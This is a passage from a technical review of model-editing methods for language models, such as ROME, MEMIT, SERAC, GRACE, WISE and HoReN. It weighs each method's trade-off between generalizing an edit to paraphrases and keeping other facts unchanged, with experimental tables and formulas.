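This does not have to damage the model's recall of her birthplace. An unedited model also has just one vector at "Darrieux" whichever relation follows, and its later layers extract the information that relation requires. A good edit would change only the part of the vector that concerns her mother tongue. But the editor mainly searches for a vector that makes "English" likely after the edit prompt, and one that makes "English" likely after any mention of Darrieux meets that goal just as well. Ye and colleagues call the method's bias ambiguous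 because it fits both the intended update and this cruder rule.

The crude rule would get a perfect score on CounterFact. It produces "English" for the edit prompt and both paraphrases, and it doesn't change the answers for Montesquieu and the other nearby subjects. It fails on the birthplace and negation queries from the running example, and on the consequence query, where it gives "English" instead of "England". CounterFact's generalization and locality scores don't include any of these three queries.

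### How often the new answer appears in the wrong place

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, built the EVOKE test set to look for such rules. In one example, an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft. Some test prompts keep the subject and change the relation (when was Microsoft founded?), and others keep the relation and change the subject (who founded Amazon?). The editor fails a prompt if the edited model gives "Steve Jobs" a higher probability than the right answer.

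Ye and colleagues ran EVOKE on newer models. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first column gives the percentage of paraphrased prompts on which the new object was more probable than the old answer, so higher is better. The other two columns give the percentage of prompts on which the new object was more probable than the right answer, so lower is better.

| Editor | Paraphrases | Same subject, other relation | Other subject, same relation |
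|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.49 | 2.18 | 10.44 |
| Fine-tuning | 98.69 | 88.21 | 92.22 |
| MEND | 77.55 | 25.98 | 60.12 |
| ROME | 99.22 | 57.42 | 15.50 |
| MEMIT | 99.42 | 72.93 | 18.28 |

MEMIT also failed more often on prompts about the edited subject than on prompts about other subjects, at 70.31 versus 21.15 percent on Mistral-7B and 75.33 versus 18.60 percent on Qwen3.5-9B. The unedited models already failed some of these prompts, so MEMIT itself added 68 to 71 percentage points for the edited subject and 5 to 8 for other subjects.

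The last column shows the kind of locality that CounterFact measures, and ROME and MEMIT look best there. Fine-tuning did badly in both columns, and MEND did worse on other subjects than on the edited one. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning and MEND tie the new answer to the relation as well as the subject, and suggest that this is because both methods work from the whole prompt. Where an edit spills over therefore depends on the editing method.

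Ye and colleagues' caption describes the failure rate as how often MEMIT "outputs" the new object, but their appendix defines it as how often the new object is more probable than the right answer. This can happen even when the model's top choice is a third word. Zhang and colleagues also measured the probabilities themselves, using the older GPT-J. On prompts about the same subject but a different relation, the new object's average probability was 0.63 percent before editing, 33.45 percent after MEMIT and 54.15 percent after ROME. The right answer's average probability fell from 6.95 percent to 2.90 percent after MEMIT and 1.80 percent after ROME. At least in that model, the edits gave the wrong answer a high average probability, not just a higher one than the right answer.

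Shared keys can also make a second edit about a subject interfere with the first. For example, an edit to a basketball player's team can stop working after another edit changes his citizenship. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* tested six editors for this problem and found it only in ROME, MEMIT and PMET, which all take their key from the subject's last token. CounterFact is poorly suited to detecting the problem because it averages only 1.1 records per subject.

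### Why the same shortcut helps with paraphrases

A key that does not depend on the relation also does not depend on the relation's wording. The edit takes effect whenever a question uses Darrieux's name, so it scores well on paraphrase tests.

*Everything is Editable* (2024) includes a comparison that supports this. On a test set called KEBench, it compares ordinary ROME and MEMIT edits with edits at the last token of the question:

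| Editor | Position of the edit | Original question | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Subject's last token | 77.90% | 68.40% |
| ROME | Question's last token | 44.10% | 23.60% |
| MEMIT | Subject's last token | 74.80% | 64.30% |
| MEMIT | Question's last token | 37.60% | 27.10% |

Paraphrase accuracy dropped partly because some edits failed even on the original question. But it also fell as a share of accuracy on the original question, from 88 to 54 percent for ROME and from 86 to 72 percent for MEMIT.

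Moving the edit can reduce the damage to other facts about the subject. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) scrambled the words for the relation inside three models and restored internal states one at a time, as Meng and colleagues had done for the subject. The states that mattered most were at the relation's last token, which was also the last token of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, information about the relation accumulated there until about layer 36 of 48. ROME edits an earlier layer, at an earlier token.

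Their editor, RETS, edits at the relation's last token in a later layer, where the model has processed both the subject and the relation. A plain edit there spilled over to other subjects with the same relation, so they added a constraint that makes the edited subject easier to tell apart from its neighbours. With the constraint, RETS beat earlier locate-then-edit methods by over 30 percent on unrelated facts about the edited subject and stayed competitive on the usual tests. Moving the edit therefore does not remove spillover by itself. It can shift the damage from other facts about the edited subject, such as Darrieux's birthplace, to the same relation for other subjects, such as Montesquieu's native language.

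Diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens, are a useful comparison because a subject's tokens can draw on words that come after them. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* reports that in one such model, LLaDA-8B, the first attention layer already mixes the relation's wording into the vector at the subject. When the subject's tokens could draw only on the relation's words, 84 percent of that layer's effect on recall remained. The keys for Darrieux's birthplace and her mother tongue should therefore differ, which ought to make it easier to edit one without changing the other. But two wordings of the mother tongue question also have different keys, which the paper gives as the reason ROME-style edits carry over poorly to paraphrases in these models.

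Zhang and colleagues tested the connection more directly by giving MEMIT extra examples. Adding paraphrases of the edit improved its paraphrase score but worsened its results on every other test. Adding other facts about the same subject, such as the location of Microsoft's headquarters, improved its results on all four tests for misplaced answers. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, loosening the limit on how far the weights could move increased both the paraphrase score and misplaced answers.

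A better paraphrase score can therefore come from a stronger shortcut. A researcher who tunes an editor on CounterFact might raise its generalization score this way, see no change on nearby subjects, and conclude that the editor has improved, even though the model has become less accurate on other facts about each edited subject.

### A scope gate that relies on the subject

SERAC uses a trained scope gate instead of changing the weights, so it has no key at the subject's last token. It still has a similar problem.

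Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models*, added a new kind of locality question to CounterFact. They collected other Wikidata facts about each edited subject and turned them into questions whose answers should stay the same. They then made 1,024 edits and measured how often each editor preserved the original answer:

| Editor | Nearby subjects | Same subject, other relation |
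|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 89.3% | 33.1% |
| SERAC with negative examples | 89.4% | 63.4% |
| EREN | 97.0% | 95.9% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that SERAC's gate had learned to rely too heavily on the subject. For the second row, they trained SERAC with similar-looking questions as negative examples, to which the edit should not apply. This nearly doubled the share of same-subject answers that SERAC preserved, but accuracy on questions inside the scope fell from 96.9 to 93.9 percent. Their own editor, EREN, uses the language model itself to determine whether a stored edit is relevant, and it scored 96.9 percent inside the scope.

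The position of the key can't explain SERAC's result. The training data is a more likely cause. Chen and colleagues trained SERAC on zsRE, whose unrelated questions are usually about a different subject, so a gate could do well there by checking little more than whether the subject matches.

It is hard to automatically produce good negative examples about the same subject, meaning questions whose answers the edit should not change. In a sample of 128 edits from their extended CounterFact, Chen and colleagues found that 36.9 percent of the questions labelled as outside the edit's scope were actually within it. One mislabelled question, for an edit making English Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, was "What language does Danielle Darrieux speak?" They filtered out such cases with another language model before their tests. An editor trained on the unfiltered labels would learn to keep some answers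 that the edit should change.

### Negated edits and true-or-false questions

The shortcut should also make an edit insensitive to the words between the subject and the answer. Liu and colleagues tested this in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, which introduced the negated prompt in the running example. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four datasets and nine locate-then-edit methods: MEMIT, RECT, EMMET, PMET, PRUNE, AdaEdit, AlphaEdit, NAMET and MEMIT-LTI. For each combination, they made 2,000 edits in batches of 100.

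They also negated the edits themselves, so that the editor had to install "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". Combining plain and negated edits with plain and negated test prompts gives four cases. In each, they counted how often the model's output exactly matched the edit's object, here "English". These are the percentages for MEMIT:

| Edit | Test prompt | "English" would be | Llama, CounterFact | Qwen, CounterFact | Llama, WikiCounterFact |
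|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is English" | "is" | right | 98.2 | 93.4 | 77.5 |
| "is English" | "is not" | wrong | 69.4 | 72.2 | 6.2 |
| "is not English" | "is not" | right | 97.8 | 84.9 | 73.7 |
| "is not English" | "is" | wrong | 81.5 | 74.4 | 43.6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that it makes little difference whether the edit or the test prompt uses "is" or "is not". The CounterFact results mostly support this. However, they also write that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, which their own figures for WikiCounterFact contradict. On that dataset, Llama models edited with the nine methods produced the new object on only 4 to 8 percent of the negated prompts. The edited models may not have understood the negation, since they could have continued with some other phrase. By a looser measure, which counts a failure whenever the new object is more probable than the old one, MEMIT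 failed on 80.3 percent of the same prompts.

More seriously, Liu and colleagues give no results for unedited models on the negated prompts. If unedited Llama often continues "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", then the edit has only replaced "French" with "English" in a mistake the model was already making. There is some reason to suspect this, because Qin and colleagues found that a negated prompt about Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship had almost the same gradient as the plain one. Without a baseline, we can't attribute the 69.4 percent in the second row to editing alone.

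The result in the last row is harder to explain away because its test prompt contains no negation. After an edit stating that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English, the right answer is still "French". Jeong and colleagues found that unedited Llama3-8B-Instruct gave the requested false answer on less than 1 percent of CounterFact edits. After the negated edits, the rate was between 75.6 and 86.4 percent for all nine methods. The edits made "English" more likely after "Darrieux is not", and the change carried over to "Darrieux is". A weak grasp of negation in the original model may have contributed, but we would also expect this result from an edit made before the model reaches the word "not".

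In a second test, Liu and colleagues asked the edited models whether statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. A model that has only learned to produce "English" after her name would not necessarily answer "True". On CounterFact, the edited Llama models answered "True" 46.1 to 76.5 percent of the time and the edited Qwen models 27.0 to 37.3 percent. These rates were well below the same editors' scores for producing the new object.

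These shares are hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues excluded statements that a model had judged true both before and after the edit, but kept those that went from true to false. If a model accepts 30 of 100 statements before editing and 70 afterwards, including the original 30, it scores 40 out of 70, or 57 percent, although it now accepts 70 percent of the statements. The exclusion probably matters most on zsRE, where the edits are true and a model may have accepted many of them already. The shares could also be too high. The test contains no statements that should be judged false after the edit, such as one giving Darrieux's mother tongue as German, so some of the "True" answers could come from models that became more inclined to answer "True" to anything.

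Even so, Llama's results on CounterFact don't look like a pure shortcut, which would leave most of these judgments unchanged. Chen and colleagues' tests of SERAC show an example of such a shortcut. After an edit about the UK's prime minister, SERAC was asked whether it was true that Boris Johnson held the office, and it answered "Boris Johnson". It got all 512 questions of this kind wrong. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to the small separate model that SERAC uses to answer questions about edits.

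### Whether precise edits have to be shortcuts

Liu and colleagues compare editing to an adversarial attack, such as a tiny change to a picture of a panda that makes an image classifier label it a gibbon. An attacker looks for the smallest change that produces the chosen output, whether or not it has anything to do with what pandas and gibbons look like. A locate-then-edit method similarly looks for the position with the most influence over the output and changes the model there. They argue from their results that this precision conflicts with what they call semantic completeness, and that the conflict is intrinsic to this way of editing.

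Their explanation has two parts, though, and only the first implies an intrinsic conflict. The first is that a small change at a single influential position favours shortcuts. The second is that the editor's objective rewards the model for producing "English" without training it on when not to. If the second part is the main cause, negative examples should help without any change to where or how the editor works. The experiments can't separate the two, because the negated edits also rewarded the models for producing "English", and none of the nine methods learned from a prompt where "English" would be wrong.

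The evidence favours missing examples as the reason edits spill over to other relations. Zhang and colleagues improved MEMIT by adding extra facts about the subject, without changing the position of its edits. Their LTI constraints, used in MEMIT-LTI, also leave the position unchanged. The constraints keep the edited model's subject vector and output probabilities close to those of the unedited model when it is given the new fact in its prompt. When ROME edited GPT-J with these constraints, the average probability of the new object on same-subject prompts fell from 54.15 to 10.18 percent, while the paraphrase score fell only from 99.27 to 96.27 percent.

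Spillover also depends on how the editor searches for the new value. Ye and colleagues found that MEMIT's usual learning rate makes the subject's new vector much longer than the model's normal vectors, even though MEMIT has a step that limits the vector's length. The lower learning rate that beat MEMIT-LTI in their tests also brought the vectors back to a normal length, with no change to the position of the edit or the update formula.

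The cause of spillover to negated prompts is less clear. MEMIT-LTI produced the new object on 66.9 percent of Liu and colleagues' negated CounterFact prompts, hardly better than MEMIT's 69.4 percent. MEMIT-LTI's constraints use the plain edit prompt, so they don't directly constrain how the edited model handles "is not". Adding negative examples that contain "is not" might fix this, or the original model might handle negation too poorly for any edit at the subject to succeed.

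Edits at this position may not have to be shortcuts, because one vector can serve several relations. Before the edit, the same vector at "Darrieux" lets the model give French as her mother tongue and Bordeaux as her birthplace, so a vector that changes just one of these answers probably exists. In Ye and colleagues' chat experiments, ROME-edited models often reasoned correctly from the new fact to a different answer, which suggests that editors sometimes come close to such a vector.

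Finding such a vector requires information that the edit request does not contain. The methods that supplied this information generalized slightly less well. ROME with LTI lost 3 points on paraphrases, and SERAC with negative examples lost 3 points of in-scope accuracy while gaining 30 points on same-subject questions.

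## Editors that are given or taught a boundary

With ROME and similar editors, an edit affects every input to some degree, but other editors use a rule to limit which inputs it affects. Some put a scope gate in front of the model, which compares each input with the stored edits and leaves the model's behavior unchanged when none applies. Others change the weights, but learn from examples which answers should change and which should not. Both approaches have improved generalization and locality together in some tests, so the older editors had not reached a fixed limit on achieving both.

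### SERAC's scope gate

SERAC, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced along with their definition of scope, leaves the original model $f$ untouched. It keeps each edit as a piece of text in a memory. A gate $g$ estimates the probability that an input $x$ is in the scope of a stored edit $z_i$, and SERAC picks the edit $z_{i^*}$ with the highest probability. A separate answering model $h$ takes over if that probability is at least one half:

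$$\tilde{f}(x) = \begin{cases} h(z_{i^*}, x) & \text{if } g(z_{i^*}, x) \ge 0.5 \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the Darrieux edit is in memory, a good gate gives the paraphrase a high probability and the Montesquieu prompt a low one. The answering model then receives the edit sentence and the paraphrase, and produces "English". The original model still produces "French" for the Montesquieu prompt.

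The gate and the answering model train separately, on a dataset of example edits. For each edit $z$, the gate learns from an input inside the scope and one outside it, by minimizing

$$-\log g(z, x_{in}) - \log\big(1 - g(z, x_{out})\big)$$

The answering model trains only on inputs inside the scope, so its training data includes no questions that the gate should have held back. When Mitchell and colleagues tested it on hard questions of that kind, it answered 4.2 percent correctly.

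These are their results for ten edits at a time on T5-large, using QA-hard, the test set with difficult inputs on both sides of the boundary:

| Editor | In-scope answers correct | Out-of-scope answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 32.1% | 10.9% |
| MEND | 47.8% | 25.5% |
| SERAC's gate, with T5-large answering | 27.8% | 2.7% |
| SERAC | 91.3% | 2.8% |

In the third row, the gate finds the right edit and puts it in the prompt of the unedited T5-large, which mostly fails to use it. A good gate therefore preserves locality, but generalization also requires a model that can apply the edit.

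Most of SERAC's remaining errors come from the gate. It correctly classified 98.5 percent of easy in-scope questions but only 85.5 percent of hard ones, while the answering model got 98.7 percent of the hard ones right. On the fact-checking test, the gate rejected 99.3 percent of easy out-of-scope claims and 70.6 percent of hard ones.

### A radius around each edit

GRACE, an editor from 2023, needs no example edits. For each edit, it stores a key, a value and a radius. The key is the vector that the edit prompt produces at one layer of the model, and the value is a replacement vector trained to make the model give the new answer. If a later input produces a vector at that layer within the radius of a stored key, GRACE replaces that vector with the value. Otherwise the model runs as usual.

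GRACE adjusts the radii as it receives new edits. If a new edit is near an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE expands that key's radius to cover it. If the answers differ, it shrinks the existing key's radius and adds a new key, so that the two regions don't overlap.

GRACE protects locality almost perfectly but barely generalizes to paraphrases. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) made zsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B one after another. After 1,000 edits, GRACE scored 93 percent on reliability, 100 on locality and 8 on generalization. Even after a single edit, its generalization was only 36 percent, the same as the unedited model's score on the dataset.

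Wang and colleagues suggest that paraphrases match no stored key. That fits the result for a single edit but doesn't explain the later drop to 8 percent, because a model whose gate never opened would keep its unedited score. Presumably some paraphrases matched the key of a different edit.

### What a threshold can and cannot do

An obvious response is to make the radius larger. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of this on GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, using an editor that represents each edit by a cloud of examples instead of a single key. For each CounterFact edit, a language model writes 100 paraphrases of the prompt. The editor records the unedited model's last-layer vectors for these prompts, first without and then with added instructions that bring out the new answer. It then computes a linear map, $m(h) = Ah + b$, that carries the mean and covariance of the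 first set of vectors to those of the second.

At test time, SAKE applies the map only if the prompt's embedding $e(x)$, a vector that represents its meaning, is close enough to the centre $\mu$ of the paraphrases:

$$\|e(x) - \mu\| < \epsilon$$

Scialanga and colleagues varied $\epsilon$ on 150 CounterFact edits. Increasing $\epsilon$ applied the map to more prompts, which raised generalization and lowered locality. They chose 6.75 for CounterFact, and 5.5 and 5.3 for RippleEdits.

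The shape of such a curve depends on how the gate measures distance, so the curve is not a law about editing. Suppose four paraphrases of an edit are at distances 2, 4, 6 and 8 from the centre, and four out-of-scope prompts are at 5, 7, 9 and 11. A better measure might put the paraphrases at 1, 2, 3 and 5 and the other prompts at 6, 8, 9 and 11, so that a radius between 5 and 6 separates the two groups.

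| Threshold | Old measure: paraphrases edited | Old measure: other prompts unchanged | Better measure: paraphrases edited | Better measure: other prompts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 5.5 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 8.5 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Under the old similarity measure, each step down the table edits more of the paraphrases but also changes more of the other prompts, and no threshold gets every prompt right. The better measure has a threshold that does. The threshold sets a point on the curve that trades generalization against locality, and the curve itself depends on the similarity measure.

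Mitchell and colleagues tested two kinds of gate for SERAC. The faster one turns the edit and the input into separate vectors and measures the distance between them. The slower one processes both texts together, so it can compare each word of one with each word of the other. When both gates used distilBERT, a small language model, joint processing raised in-scope accuracy on QA-hard from 92.1 to 98.3 percent and cut the share of changed out-of-scope answers from 2.9 to 0.9 percent. On fact-checking, accuracy rose from 79.2 to 83.1 percent and changed out-of-scope answers fell from 24.7 to 7.4 percent.

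Locality improved most on fact-checking, perhaps because many of its claims involve quantities. A single vector does not easily capture the difference between 105,000 and 111,000 deaths.

Generalization can also improve without changing the gate. When Scialanga and colleagues replaced SAKE's map with a plain shift from the old mean to the new one, generalization on GPT-2 XL fell from 84.85 to 35.45 percent, while locality was essentially unaffected because the gate was the same. With the full map, SAKE scored higher than ROME on GPT-2 XL in generalization (84.85 against 73.70 percent) and slightly higher in locality (84.52 against 82.67 percent). On Llama-2-7B, SAKE's generalization was 14 points higher than ROME's, but its locality was 8 points lower.

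### WISE and the "impossible triangle"

Wang and colleagues made a stronger claim about the older editors. When edits arrive in a long sequence, they wrote, reliability, generalization and locality form an "impossible triangle". Editors that change the weights damage old knowledge and earlier edits, and editors that look up stored vectors don't generalize. These are their results for LLaMA-2-7B on zsRE, in percent, with reliability, generalization and locality in that order:

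| Editor | After 1 edit | After 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on forgetting | 96 / 95 / 2 | 76 / 69 / 8 |
| MEND | 95 / 93 / 98 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| ROME | 85 / 80 / 99 | 1 / 1 / 0 |
| MEMIT, editing in batches | 84 / 81 / 99 | 69 / 65 / 62 |
| GRACE | 99 / 36 / 100 | 93 / 8 / 100 |
| WISE | 98 / 92 / 100 | 77 / 72 / 100 |

Wang and colleagues observe the triangle in test results but do not prove that it must hold, and they present their own editor, WISE, as a way to avoid it. The pattern is specific to long sequences of edits, since MEND scored at least 93 percent on all three requirements after one edit. Much of the decline in ROME's and MEND's scores is a general collapse in which reliability falls along with everything else.

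WISE copies one of the model's weight matrices, $W$, and makes every edit in the copy, $W'$. For an input with key $k$ at that layer, its router computes

$$\Delta(x) = \|(W' - W)\,k\|$$

and uses the copy only if $\Delta(x)$ exceeds a threshold, which is the smallest value that any edit prompt produced. This is the length of the change that the edits would make to the input. ROME lets every such change through, however small, whereas WISE discards the ones below the threshold.

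For this to work, edit prompts need large values of $\Delta$ and unrelated inputs need small ones. WISE therefore adds a penalty while it trains the copy on an edit prompt $x_e$ and an irrelevant input $x_i$:

$$\max(0, \Delta(x_i) - \alpha) + \max(0, \beta - \Delta(x_e)) + \max\big(0, \gamma - (\Delta(x_e) - \Delta(x_i))\big)$$

The penalty is zero once the irrelevant input scores below $\alpha$, the edit prompt scores above $\beta$ and the gap between them is at least $\gamma$. Removing the penalty lowered WISE's locality after 1,000 edits from 100 to 72 percent but raised its reliability and generalization by 7 points each. WISE therefore still traded some reliability and generalization for locality.

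WISE also trains different groups of edits on different random subsets of the copy's weights and then merges them, to stop the edits from overwriting each other. Another version keeps several copies and picks the one with the largest $\Delta$. After 3,000 edits, that version averaged 73 percent over the three requirements. When the right copy was always chosen, the average was 82 percent. Locality was 100 percent either way, so choosing the wrong copy lowered only reliability and generalization.

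### HoReN at 50,000 edits

HoReN keeps GRACE's basic design but changes how it compares vectors. Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) argue in *HoReN* that a vector's direction identifies the fact, while its length varies with the wording of the prompt. HoReN averages the vectors from the last part of the prompt (the final 60 percent of tokens for most models), scales the average to length one, and compares this query $q$ with the stored keys by cosine similarity.

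Before matching, HoReN moves the query a small distance towards the keys it most resembles:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{20\,q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{20\,q \cdot k_j}}, \qquad q' = \text{norm}\Big(0.9\,q + 0.1\,\text{norm}\big(\textstyle\sum_i p_i k_i\big)\Big)$$

Here "norm" scales a vector to length one. The step comes from Hopfield networks, a model of memory in which repeated updates pull a partial cue towards a stored pattern. A paraphrase close to one key puts nearly all its weight on that key and moves towards it. An unrelated prompt spreads its weight over many keys and should barely move. If the best match for $q'$ is above a threshold (0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B), HoReN adds that edit's stored vector to the layer's output.

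After 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3.1-8B, generalization was 7 percent for GRACE, 33 percent for GRACE with vectors scaled to length one, and 93 percent for HoReN. Locality was 99 percent or higher for all three.

However, the ablation doesn't fully separate the effect of a better measure from that of a looser threshold. If a query is close to only one key, with cosine $s$, the update raises the cosine to about $(0.9s + 0.1)/\sqrt{0.82 + 0.18s}$. A query that starts at 0.82 ends just above 0.85, so for such queries the update has much the same effect as lowering the threshold to 0.82. Fang and colleagues kept the threshold fixed in the comparison, so it doesn't show how well cosine matching alone would do with a lower threshold.

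Repeating the update brings the tradeoff back. Locality was about 95 percent with two updates, about 60 percent with four, and near 7 percent with eight or more. Fang and colleagues prove that the undamped version of the update always settles at a fixed point among the stored keys. Repeated updates pull in unrelated prompts along with the paraphrases, so HoReN stops after one.

With that single step, HoReN kept reliability above 99 percent and generalization above 91 percent over 50,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3.1-8B, while locality declined from 100 to 89 percent. AlphaEdit had fallen to 21 percent reliability and 2 percent locality after 10,000 edits. Fang and colleagues say HoReN is stable because new entries do not move existing boundaries. But each new entry adds another region in which an unrelated prompt can land, which may explain the slow loss of locality.

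### LadderEdit, which leaves the gate to others

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also tested 50,000 edits, but their editor, *LadderEdit*, addresses storage. For each edit, it trains a separate LoRA adapter (a small set of weight changes) and then compresses it. The compressed adapter must pass a check on the edit prompt, some paraphrases and some unrelated prompts. If it fails, LadderEdit tries a less compressed version. In a test with 1,000 zsRE edits, about 79 percent of adapters passed at the highest compression.

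After Qwen2.5-7B received 50,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a large test set built from Wikidata, LadderEdit scored 75 percent on reliability, 84 on generalization and 98 on locality. GRACE scored 99, 28 and 100 in the same test. The comparison is uneven because Yu and colleagues gave LadderEdit the correct adapter for each test prompt, while GRACE had to find the right edit itself. LadderEdit's scores therefore assume a gate that never picks the wrong edit.

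They tested real retrieval on 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B:

| How LadderEdit found the adapter | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the right one | 95% | 91% | 100% |
| Search model trained on edit prompts | 90% | 86% | 99% |
| Off-the-shelf embeddings | 85% | 81% | 98% |

The losses are modest, but this test had a fiftieth as many edits to choose from.

Comparing scores between these papers is risky. Fang and colleagues report 2 percent generalization for GRACE on Llama-3-8B after 1,000 zsRE edits, and Yu and colleagues report 37 percent for the same setup. The papers also test locality differently. The locality questions in Fang and colleagues' version of WikiBigEdit share a subject with the edit and use related relations, while Yu and colleagues describe their locality prompts as unrelated.

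### MEND's training loss

An editor can also learn a boundary and build it into the weight change itself. MEND's hypernetwork does this by practising on example edits. For each one, it changes the model's weights from $\theta$ to $\tilde{\theta}$ and then receives a penalty with two terms:

$$L = c_e \cdot \big[-\log p_{\tilde{\theta}}(y'_e \mid x'_e)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big[p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x_{loc}) \,\|\, p_{\tilde{\theta}}(\cdot \mid x_{loc})\big]$$

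The term on the left is small when the edited model gives the right answer $y'_e$ to $x'_e$, an input from the equivalence neighbourhood. The KL term is small when the model's predictions on an unrelated input, $x_{loc}$, have not changed. Training the hypernetwork to reduce the total teaches it to turn a single edit request into a change that also works on rewordings and leaves predictions on other inputs unchanged. De Cao and colleagues used the same two objectives, but treated locality as a constraint.

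The constant $c_e$ sets the weight of generalization relative to locality, so it selects a balance between them, as SAKE's threshold does. How well the hypernetwork performs at that balance depends on its design and its training examples. MEND draws its unrelated training inputs at random from the dataset, so it gets little training in leaving nearby subjects unchanged. This may be why it did so badly on those subjects in the CounterFact and EVOKE tests.

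MEND also becomes less effective as edits accumulate. In Wang and colleagues' tests, its generalization fell from 93 percent after one edit to 28 percent after ten and zero after 100. This is probably because its hypernetwork was trained on the original weights, and each edit moves the model further from them. SERAC, which never changes the model, performed almost as well with 75 edits as with one in Mitchell and colleagues' tests.

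### Fine-tuning with added examples

In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024), Gangadhar and Stratos used boundary examples without a hypernetwork by adding them directly to the training data. They fine-tuned on paraphrases of each edit and on facts that should stay the same, either random or similar to the edited fact. They also trained only on the answer's probability rather than the whole sentence's. With these changes, ordinary fine-tuning matched or beat specialized editors on zsRE and CounterFact, on a score that combines the three requirements.

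In Meng and colleagues' earlier tests, a limit on weight changes protected facts about nearby subjects but made edits carry over less well to paraphrases, because the limit weakens an edit everywhere. Examples specify that the model's answers to paraphrases should change while its answers about nearby subjects stay the same.

Similarly, when Scialanga and colleagues gave SAKE more paraphrases to learn from, its reliability and generalization rose and its locality did not fall. With 50 paraphrases, it reached 92 percent reliability and 84 percent generalization on 150 CounterFact edits.

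Extra examples don't help every editor. Scialanga and colleagues also gave MEMIT ten logical consequences of each RippleEdits fact as additional simultaneous edits. On GPT-2 XL, MEMIT then did worse than plain ROME in all four categories they tested. With the subject's aliases, for instance, MEMIT scored 10.10 percent and ROME scored 51.96. MEMIT's keys depend on the subject, so several of these edits probably had nearly the same key but needed different values.

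### What KLOD gained and gave up

KLOD, the fine-tuning method from August 2026, changes the balance between generalization and locality without a gate. In the 3,000-edit CounterFact tests on Llama3-8B-Instruct, it generalized somewhat less than LocFT-BF but had much better locality. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it did better than LocFT-BF on both.

The Llama result alone doesn't show whether KLOD improved the tradeoff or only moved to a different point on the same tradeoff curve. LocFT-BF might have reached similar scores if tuned to make weaker edits. The Qwen result is clearer because LocFT-BF had room to improve on both requirements there, so its scores were not at the limit of the tradeoff.

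The same reasoning applies to SERAC's slower gate and to HoReN. Each of these results shows that an earlier tradeoff was specific to a particular editor, but none shows that the remaining conflict can be removed. In the Llama test, KLOD still changed more than half of the answers about nearby subjects.

### Who supplies the boundary

All these methods need information that the edit request does not contain. SERAC and MEND need a dataset of example edits, and SAKE needs dozens of paraphrases for each fact. HoReN needs no examples for an individual edit, but for each model Fang and colleagues tuned its threshold and the share of tokens it averages. The threshold is 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.55 for Qwen2.5-7B.

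A boundary learned this way is least reliable on inputs unlike the ones used to set it. HoReN's locality was 98 percent after 2,000 edits on zsRE, but 63.1 percent after 3,000 edits on WikiBigEdit, where the locality questions resemble the edits. Fang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to WikiBigEdit's more complicated sentences. Another reason is probably that the questions share subjects with the edits, since SERAC's gate, trained on zsRE, had the same weakness until Chen and colleagues added negative examples about the edited subject.

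SAKE, which measures distance between whole prompts, also has trouble with questions about other facts concerning the edited subject. On RippleEdits it answered 58.39 percent of these correctly with GPT-2 XL and 56.93 percent with Llama-2-7B. Those scores were well above ROME's 39.43 and 29.90 percent, but far below SAKE's locality on CounterFact. Scialanga and colleagues add that their method can't easily include reversed relations, such as a question that names the object and asks for the subject.

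Yu and colleagues measured the effect of matching the examples to the test. LadderEdit normally checks its compressed adapters on one set of paraphrases and is scored on another. When they used the test paraphrases for the check instead, and changed nothing else, generalization after 1,000 zsRE edits rose from 91 to 97 percent.

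## Mathematical arguments that the two demands conflict

The definition of an edit allows generalization and locality to be compatible. Suppose an editor has a full list of the inputs in the scope of the Darrieux edit and the right new answer to each. It can store the list as a lookup table, give the stored answer to any input on the list, and pass every other input to the unedited model. This fully satisfies both demands, provided that both are defined using the same scope.

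Any proof of a conflict therefore has to assume a limit that the lookup table does not have. The editor may not know the scope, since the edit request doesn't contain it. The editor may be restricted to certain kinds of change, such as adding one fixed matrix to the weights. Or the model may give two inputs the same internal vector at the edited layer, so no change at that layer can treat them differently. The arguments below mostly combine a restriction on the kind of change with an assumption about how the model arranges its facts.

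### Interference between overlapping keys

A layer with three dimensions can store three features in perpendicular directions. If it stores six, some of the directions must overlap, which is called superposition. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) worked out how this overlap affects a model over a long series of ROME edits.

Each edit $i$ changes the value at its own key $k_i$ by some vector $\delta_i$. After $n$ edits, the value of an unrelated fact with key $k_j$ has moved by

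$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_i, k_j)\,\delta_i$$

Here $p(k_i, k_j)$ is the share $\beta(k_j)$ that ROME's formula gives for an edit at $k_i$. For a fact edited earlier in the series, the same sum includes only the edits made after it, so the first edits are subject to the most interference.

Hu and colleagues conclude that lossless editing requires every $p$ to be zero, and that superposition is the fundamental reason editors fail after many edits. "Lossless" means no stored value changes, which is stricter than locality because a value can shift slightly without changing the model's answer.

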